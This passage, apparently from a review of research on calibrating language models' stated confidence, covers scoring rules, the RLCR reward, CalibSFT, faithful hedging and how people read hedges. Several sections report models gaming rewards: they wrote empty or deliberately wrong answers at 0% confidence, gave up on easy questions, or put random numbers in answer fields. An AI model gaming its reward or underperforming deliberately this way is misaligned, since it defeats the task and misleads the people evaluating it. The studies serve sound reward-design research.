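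Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. The proposal is new in that it would state the threshold in every question, and would do so in the main tests that developers compete on. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. Stating the penalty in the question makes it possible for one model to do best at every threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious model scores higher than a bold one can depend on the size of the undisclosed penalty.

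The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while its GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, 26% incorrectly and declined the rest. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy alone ranks o4-mini slightly higher. If a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and declining scored zero, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, both worse than declining every question.

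Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough to make it decline when it should. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added the scoring rule to SimpleQA questions for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, because they still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

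Using such a score as a training reward also teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold, while a user may need to know whether it is 55% or 95%. Damani's team trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. When they then asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, the ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after ordinary RLVR.

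### A reward for the answer and the percentage

Damani and colleagues call their own method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the RLVR reward minus the Brier score. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At 60%, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36.

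Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The first term is worth p on average. The opening section showed that the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For a given answer, the highest reward the model can earn is p², which it gets by stating q = p. Because p² grows with p, the model also earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns nothing.

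The reward for correctness is necessary because a model can maximize the Brier score alone by giving wrong answers. A model that states its true probability p of being correct has an expected Brier reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. It can therefore reach the maximum of 0 on any question by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani's team trained a model with this reward after it had already gone through RLVR. The model soon wrote empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect ECE, a perfect Brier score and an accuracy of zero.

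Not every proper scoring rule is safe even with the reward for correctness. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest model earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected reward is negative whenever the model's chance of being right, p, is between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.07 for its best answer, and would get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

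| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | Correctness and twice the Brier score | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues checked this prediction with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time, and had an ECE of 0.02.

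### What RLCR changed

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so low confidence was often appropriate. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence level. The training algorithm sampled 32 replies to each question and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

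The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The team compared RLCR with several ways of estimating confidence in the RLVR model's answers. The method that needed the most resources was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict from the question and the RLVR model's reply whether the answer was right.

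| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, classifier trained with log score | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
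| RLVR, classifier trained with Brier score | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The low ECE alone is weak evidence that the stated percentages are informative, because a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% every time would also have a very low ECE. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for RLVR. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the percentages became informative.

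The classifiers were nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, but RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the unfamiliar questions. Damani's team suggests that the model benefits from reasoning about its uncertainty, from using the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence, and from having to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves. They did not test the last two explanations.

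Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose only to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar questions. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis hardly improved its ECE, which was 0.34 and 0.39. Leaving out the analysis also cut the RLCR model's average reply from 249 tokens to 113, close to the 92 for RLVR.

An ECE of 0.21 is still large. The model's confidence levels were also inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers sampled several replies to the same question and added up the confidence in all the different answers, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% elsewhere, though by less than the RLVR model's total did.

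The averages also hide differences between question sets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method answered about 90% of the questions correctly, the RLVR model looked well calibrated because it always stated high confidence. Someone who tested only on that set would see no reason to change the reward.

Results in mathematics favoured the classifiers more. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the classifiers had the same ECE of 0.10, down from 0.26 for RLVR, but the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR only 0.67. RLCR matched them when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analyses. But that version's accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR, and it often found the right answer and then put a random number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy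 to 49.8%.

With other models, RLCR improved calibration less or reduced accuracy more. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with both RLCR and RLVR. For Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR lowered the ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.50 to 0.20, but accuracy there was 1.6 points lower. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RLCR's accuracy in mathematics was 7.4 points lower (52.1% compared with 59.5%), but it raised AUROC there from 0.51 to 0.80. Lee and Lee compared RLCR with their own method, which also asks for confidence in the reasoning, so they had less reason to tune RLCR carefully. Their results still suggest that RLCR doesn't nearly match RLVR's accuracy for every model.

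Such losses are still possible despite the proof that RLCR rewards the best answer. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

### Which rewards a model can game

Damani's team saw deliberate wrong answers in the guessing game but not on HotpotQA, where a model trained with correctness and the log score still got 59.5% right. It was therefore unclear whether the problem matters in practice. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards are safe and shows that the others can fail on ordinary questions.

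They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule if honest confidence maximises

p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

When a model honestly states its probability p of being right, a small increase in p changes its expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p), where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers. The model therefore can't gain by choosing answers that are less likely to be right, as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence.

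The log score fails this test at low confidence. At 10%, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1, or about −1.30, while a wrong one earns ln 0.9, or about −0.11. With RLCR's reward, the right answer earns 0.19 and the wrong one −0.01. In general, the gap between RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers, f(c) − g(c), is 2c, which is zero at 0% confidence and positive above it. But if the Brier score is multiplied by k, the gap becomes 1 − k + 2kc, which is negative near 0% for any k above 1. A developer who doubled the Brier score's weight to improve calibration would reward wrong answers more than right ones at confidence below 25%.

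Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and on two sets of math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
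| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness and 0.19 times the log score | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |

The two unsafe rewards in the middle of the table sharply reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and cut it to zero on DeepMath. Some replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which may be the most helpful reply when the necessary paragraph is missing. But the model also gave this reply to easy questions, most of which it could have answered.

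The theory predicts these failures only roughly. When the reward counts the Brier score twice, giving up should get a higher reward than trying if the chance of being right is below 50%. The model lost more than half of its right answers on the hard HotpotQA questions and about a sixth on the easy ones, which fits. But it barely changed on hard BigMath problems, where its accuracy was about 32%, and it gave up on all of DeepMath. Whether a model learns to give up under an unsafe reward seems to depend on the questions and the training run.

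The last row shows a simple fix for the log score. With a weight of 0.19, a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at any confidence above about 0.5%, so there is almost no range where the model gains by giving up.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the penalties that Kalai's team proposed. Imagine that a test draws its threshold t at random after the model has stated its confidence, and counts the model as answering if its confidence is above t. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and a confidence below t earns 0. Averaging over thresholds always gives a proper and safe reward. If lower thresholds are more likely, with a density of 2(1 − t), the average for a right answer is

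2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and the average for a wrong one is −c². This is exactly the RLCR reward. A developer who cared most about avoiding confident errors could give more weight to high thresholds, and get a different safe reward.

Such choices affect whether the remaining errors lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR penalises a percentage ten points too high as much as one ten points too low. Tan's team built safe rewards that penalise the two kinds of error unequally, and across three small models, the rewards that penalised overconfidence less generally produced more of it. The correctness-only reward, which penalises neither, left the models most overconfident.

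### Models that hardly ever write a low percentage

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model writes, so a model may learn little even from a safe reward if it never states the percentages that would score higher. Wang and colleagues, whose mixed labels came up in the discussion of GPT-3, sampled ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers got high percentages too. Untrained chat models show the same clustering.

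Suppose a model states its confidence as either 95% or 40%, and writes 40% in only one of every hundred replies. If the true chance is 40%, writing 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and writing 95% has one of 0.54. The push towards a number equals its probability times the difference between its expected reward and the model's average reward. For 40%, that is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.076, 25 times as strong. In practice, the algorithm compares a handful of replies at a time, and a group of eight would include a 40% only about 8% of the time.

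When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. The model still used only a few different percentages. It had shifted between a few high numbers until its average confidence was about right, but had not learned which answers deserved less confidence. On one set of harder mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

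RLCR can improve AUROC, so the claim that it doesn't is too strong as a general finding. In the same paper's final tests, the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.824 in mathematics, compared with 0.719 for the original model and 0.732 after RLVR. Damani's team also found a clear improvement. A narrow starting range seems to limit what a model can learn from RLCR, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

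Their remedy is CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It uses the mixed labels, which average the outcome of each reply with the question's success rate, here measured over 50 replies. A right and a wrong answer to the same question therefore always get labels 50 points apart, whereas GPT-3's labels in 2022 were the same for both.

The new labels can still assign more than 40% confidence to a wrong answer if the model usually gets the question right. The ideal would be 0% if the model could recognise the wrong answer with certainty. But the average label for a question equals the model's chance of being right, so the labels are calibrated on average, and the later reinforcement learning can sharpen them.

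CalibSFT also deals with a problem from the GPT-3 experiment, where training on hard questions left the model with no high percentages to use. In the new data, 61% of the labels were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. The researchers drew the same number of examples for each label, so the model practised the whole range. They trained it to copy the confidence in every example, but the reasoning and answer only when the answer was right.

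The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
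| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination did best on every measure and was one to two points more accurate than RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods. By itself, it lowered the ECE on unfamiliar subjects but made the percentages worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Supervised training taught the model to use lower numbers, and the rewards taught it more about which answers should get them. The remaining 18-point gap on unfamiliar subjects is about as large as the one Damani's team found with a different model.

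### Supervised training without fixed labels

It is possible to use a proper scoring rule without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* fine-tunes a model on its own answers, using only whether each was right. At the point where the model writes its confidence, the method reads the probability qᵢ of every whole percentage i from 0 to 100 and minimises

Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked a percentage according to those probabilities.

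Labelling GPT-3's right answers "100%" and its wrong ones "0%" could have taught it to write "0%" throughout a sub-task with 19% accuracy. The new loss avoids this problem because its average on that sub-task would be lower for writing 19% (0.154) than for writing 0% (0.19). Every training example also gives a signal about all 101 percentages, including those the model would almost never have sampled. The signal for an unlikely percentage is still weak, because it depends on the percentage's probability in the same way as in reinforcement learning.

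Average ECE over five question sets fell after training on HotpotQA, from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 0.378 to 0.287, and its ECE on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42. RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 for a model from the same family, but the two studies used different versions of the model and different prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable.

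A negative result shows how much supervised training depends on examples of low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) registered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined a confidence label between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, training used only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right, and nearly all of these had high labels. Training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

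Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions in an unplanned run. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. When Cacioli shuffled the labels among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice with the format. Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as in the first run, so leaving out the questions with wrong answers in that run had not protected accuracy.

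The retrained model almost always stated one of two percentages. It stated 5% on about half of the questions and got 22% of them right, and it stated 95% on the other half and got 77% right. Most of the labels had been at one of those extremes because the model usually got a question right every time or never. The percentages separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but each was about 18 points from the actual accuracy.

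## Hedging in ordinary sentences

The rewards in the previous section score a percentage that the model writes in a fixed place after its answer. In ordinary conversation, a model is more likely to write "I think it was 1912". Scoring that sentence requires first deciding what probability "I think" stands for, and the survey that Tian and colleagues used shows only how a typical reader interprets such phrases. A longer reply also makes many claims. "The Titanic was a British ship. I think it sank in 1912, but I'm not sure" contains one firm claim and one doubtful one, so a single percentage for the whole reply can't express the model's confidence in each.

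### Faithful and calibrated hedges

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare a model's wording with its own consistency instead of with the truth. They give each claim two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim, judging only from the reply. Confidence is the share of further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. The faithfulness of a reply is

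1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over all its claims.

Yona's team measures confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agree, with a looser rule for agreement than Kuhn and colleagues use. If a model is asked where Barack Obama was born, it might answer "Hawaii" in one sample and "Honolulu, Hawaii" in another. Kuhn and colleagues would count these as different answers because "Hawaii" doesn't imply "Honolulu, Hawaii". Yona's team lets each answer support the other because the two don't conflict.

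Suppose a model answers "1912" in six of ten attempts and gives other years in the rest, so its confidence in 1912 is 0.6. The table shows the faithfulness of three possible replies, assuming readers take "probably" to mean 70% and "I doubt it" to mean 30%.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| It sank in 1912. | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| It probably sank in 1912. | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| It may have been 1912, but I doubt it. | 0.3 | 0.7 |

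This calculation doesn't use the correct year, so a model can be faithful but badly calibrated. For example, a model is perfectly faithful if, on each of 100 questions, it gives its main answer in six of ten attempts and uses words that readers take to mean 60%. If only 30 of those main answers are right, the model is also overconfident by 30 percentage points.

A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose another model repeats its answer every time on 50 questions and gets them all right. On 50 others, it repeats its answer in only two of ten attempts and gets 10 of them right. If it words all 100 answers as 60% likely, it is perfectly calibrated, because 60 are right. But each hedge is 0.4 away from the model's confidence, so its faithfulness is only 0.6, and readers can't tell the reliable half from the rest.

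Yona and colleagues give two reasons to prefer faithfulness to calibration as the goal. Calibration requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, and a model that can't do this would have to hedge them all equally. Calibration can also conflict with honesty. A model that has learned a conspiracy theory from its training text may repeat it every time it is asked, and a calibrated hedge such as "I'm really not sure" would misrepresent the model's confidence.

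The first reason holds only if a model's consistency is related to whether its answers are correct. Otherwise, faithful hedges are no more useful than hedging every answer equally. The second reason depends on treating consistency as the model's real confidence. GPT-4 stated lower percentages on questions about common misconceptions, even though its repeated answers often agreed. If it had some internal sign of doubt on those questions, a hedge would have been honest but would have counted as unfaithful under this measure.

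### How models hedge without training

Yona's team tested five models: three sizes of Google's Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions came from Natural Questions and from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works. The researchers sampled 20 further answers per question and used Gemini Ultra to rate how decisive the answers were and to find contradictions. When they checked 100 of Gemini Ultra's confidence scores against their own labels, the correlation was 0.97.

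A model that never hedges looks faithful on easy questions, where it gives the same answer every time. To compare models fairly, the researchers sorted answers into ten confidence bands and weighted each band equally. With this weighting, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with a plain prompt. None of them hedged, although even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA.

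Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same prompt gave it only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding worked examples lowered Gemini Ultra's PopQA score to 0.53 and raised GPT-4's to 0.63. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and sounded certain about answers that changed from one attempt to the next.

Even 0.70 is less impressive than it seems, because a model could beat every model's score by wording every claim as 50% likely. The paper treats 0.5 as the score for wording that ignores confidence, but wording every claim as 50% likely also ignores confidence and would score 0.75, since the hedges would be 0.25 away from the model's confidence on average.

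Models might still use hedges consistently in their own way. GPT-3 learned to use arbitrary names for levels of confidence, and if a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% consistent, readers who knew this could tell how consistent it was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such patterns in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's consistency over the sentences that contained it, then tested whether this average predicted the model's consistency elsewhere.

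The predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. The predictions for Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of consistency.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader who learned what "likely" means in these models' answers on one subject would have to relearn it for the next.

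### Training a model on its own consistency

Prompting a model to reflect on its confidence, as in *MetaFaith* (2025), has brought only slight improvements. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs a set of questions but not the correct answers to them.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and compared each answer with the other nine. They chose its hedge based on the share of those nine that didn't contradict it, using a table drawn from research into how people understand such phrases. For example, a share above 55% and up to 70% became "likely", and one above 90% became "certain". A second language model then rewrote the answer to include the hedge. In a version that needed less computation, a program added a sentence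 such as "It is likely." at the end. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on all ten hedged answers to each question.

In the Titanic example, each of the six "1912" answers agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, so its hedge is "likely". If the remaining answers are three "1911"s and one "1915", each "1911" agrees with two of the other nine and gets "unlikely", while the "1915" agrees with none and gets "impossible". The training data keep all ten answers in their original proportions, so the model should learn when to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer.

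The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B, an open-weight chat model. Faithfulness again gives equal weight to each band of confidence.

| Version | PopQA: faithfulness | PopQA: accuracy | Natural Questions: faithfulness | Natural Questions: accuracy | TriviaQA: faithfulness | TriviaQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.52 | 23.6% | 0.53 | 44.7% | 0.53 | 66.1% |
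| Untrained, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 24.9% | 0.60 | 48.0% | 0.59 | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 21.9% | 0.76 | 41.4% | 0.77 | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.73 | 23.1% | 0.74 | 41.1% | 0.74 | 64.9% |

Faithfulness rose on all three question sets, though the training questions came only from PopQA. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 points compared with the plain prompt, and by up to 6.9 points compared with the prompt that asked for hedges. The accuracy measure is lenient, since it counts as correct any reply that contains a correct name, even "It is impossible that ..." followed by that name.

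The trained model's hedges followed its consistency, although its score of 0.78 is only just above the 0.75 for always hedging at 50%. On PopQA, it used the whole range of phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". If it had used each phrase as often as it did, but at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, taking each phrase at the middle of its range.

Some of the resulting sentences are strange. About 54% of the trained model's PopQA replies contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". A person with so little confidence in a name would probably not offer it. Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't stop a model from being confidently wrong. The method trains the model to express how consistent its answers are, and making consistent answers correct requires other training.

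### Before or after the answer

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) used calibration as the target in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They measured P(True) for the answers of Gemini 1.0 models, corrected it using questions with known answers, and converted the result into a phrase expressing uncertainty. They then trained versions of each model to put the phrase before, within or after the answer.

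Calibration error was lowest when the hedging phrase came after the answer, as in "1912, probably". Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes from left to right, so a phrase at the end can't affect the choice of answer. An opening such as "It is unlikely that" may steer the model towards a doubtful answer, because mostly doubtful answers followed it in training.

Eikema's team found the opposite, with woven-in hedges more faithful than added ones. They suggest that woven-in hedges are easier to learn because they sound more natural. The two results are compatible, because a model that opens with "It is unlikely that" and then picks a name it seldom gives is still faithful. There is little sign that the opening steered OLMo towards worse answers, since the version with woven-in hedges was 1.2 points less accurate on PopQA but slightly more accurate on the other two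 sets. For calibration, the evidence favours putting the hedge last, at least in short answers from these Gemini models.

### Paragraphs with many claims

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated if someone who reads its text can then answer related questions with calibrated probabilities. This definition avoids having to give every phrase a fixed meaning.

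The researchers first had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on the same subject. Claude 2 combined these into one paragraph, with hedges and percentages based on how often each claim appeared, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the combined paragraphs. They then trained Llama with reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and another model, standing in for a human reader, used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a trivia question. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

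One example concerns the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The trained model gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. *Treasure Island* is right, so if a reader adopts these probabilities, the model's reward is ln 0.75, or about −0.29. If the other book had been right, the reward would have been ln 0.15, or about −1.90. The model can't raise this reward by deliberately answering wrong, as it can with some of the rewards in the previous section, because the reward depends on the probability given to the correct answer, not on whether the model correctly predicts that it will be wrong.

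The researchers then gave paragraphs to human readers, who had to ignore what they already knew and forecast the answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answer | ECE of readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct facts only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned on combined paragraphs | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

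In the first row, the ECE is exactly 100% minus the accuracy, as it would be if readers were certain of everything they read. Almost any hedging would have lowered it. But the trained model also expressed more doubt about some claims than others. Readers' forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, and accuracy was higher where the forecast probabilities were higher.

Training reduced ECE about as much on biomedical questions as on TriviaQA, but the error that remained was much larger. With a language model as the reader, ECE fell from 0.367 to 0.108 on TriviaQA and from 0.620 to 0.342 on the biomedical questions. The researchers also tested the model on writing biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on, and scored every factual claim. ECE fell from 0.601 to 0.266 and accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.8%, partly because the model made vaguer claims, which are easier to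 get right.

A paragraph can also leave unclear what a percentage covers. One biography gives 75% confidence that the designer Rory Byrne worked for Formula 1 teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". A reader can't tell whether the 75% applies to each team, to both together or to Formula 1 in general.

### What readers make of the wording

Small differences in wording can change whether people trust an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer when various phrases introduced it.

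| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I'm quite sure it's | 92% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The average ratings of "pretty sure" and "quite sure" are 40 points apart, a gap few developers would expect. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* uses average ratings to train and test hedging, but notes that people differ substantially in how they read the same phrase, which an average hides. A percentage avoids that ambiguity, though people can misinterpret numbers too.

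The explanations that models write by default do little to help readers judge whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and judge how likely its answer was to be correct. The models' internal confidence, read from token probabilities or P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For readers who saw the default explanations, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.60.

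The researchers then varied the explanations' wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and length. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, but longer explanations also raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers' calibration and AUROC both improved.

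*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that better hedges also helped people judge messages about a puzzle. Readers of generic messages rated right and wrong moves as equally likely to be correct. Adding a description of the move produced a 17-point gap between the ratings of right and wrong moves, and adding hedges as well widened it to 28 points. In an additional exploratory group, "self-hedged" messages sounded just as doubtful, but the gap was only 9 points, which suggests that hedges are less useful when they are attached to the wrong messages.

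Better judgments of a model's accuracy may not lead to better decisions if the reader has no better alternative to the model's answer. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also chose their own answers, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make those choices more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across these experiments, they accepted its answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

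In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine, and let them consult other sources. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", made participants agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

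However, the researchers added those hedges at random, to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges were not calibrated. The system was also wrong on half the questions, so almost anything that sent people to another source should have helped. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges could have driven people away from good answers. The experiment is good evidence that expressions of doubt change what people do, but it doesn't test whether calibrated doubt leads to better decisions than uncalibrated doubt.
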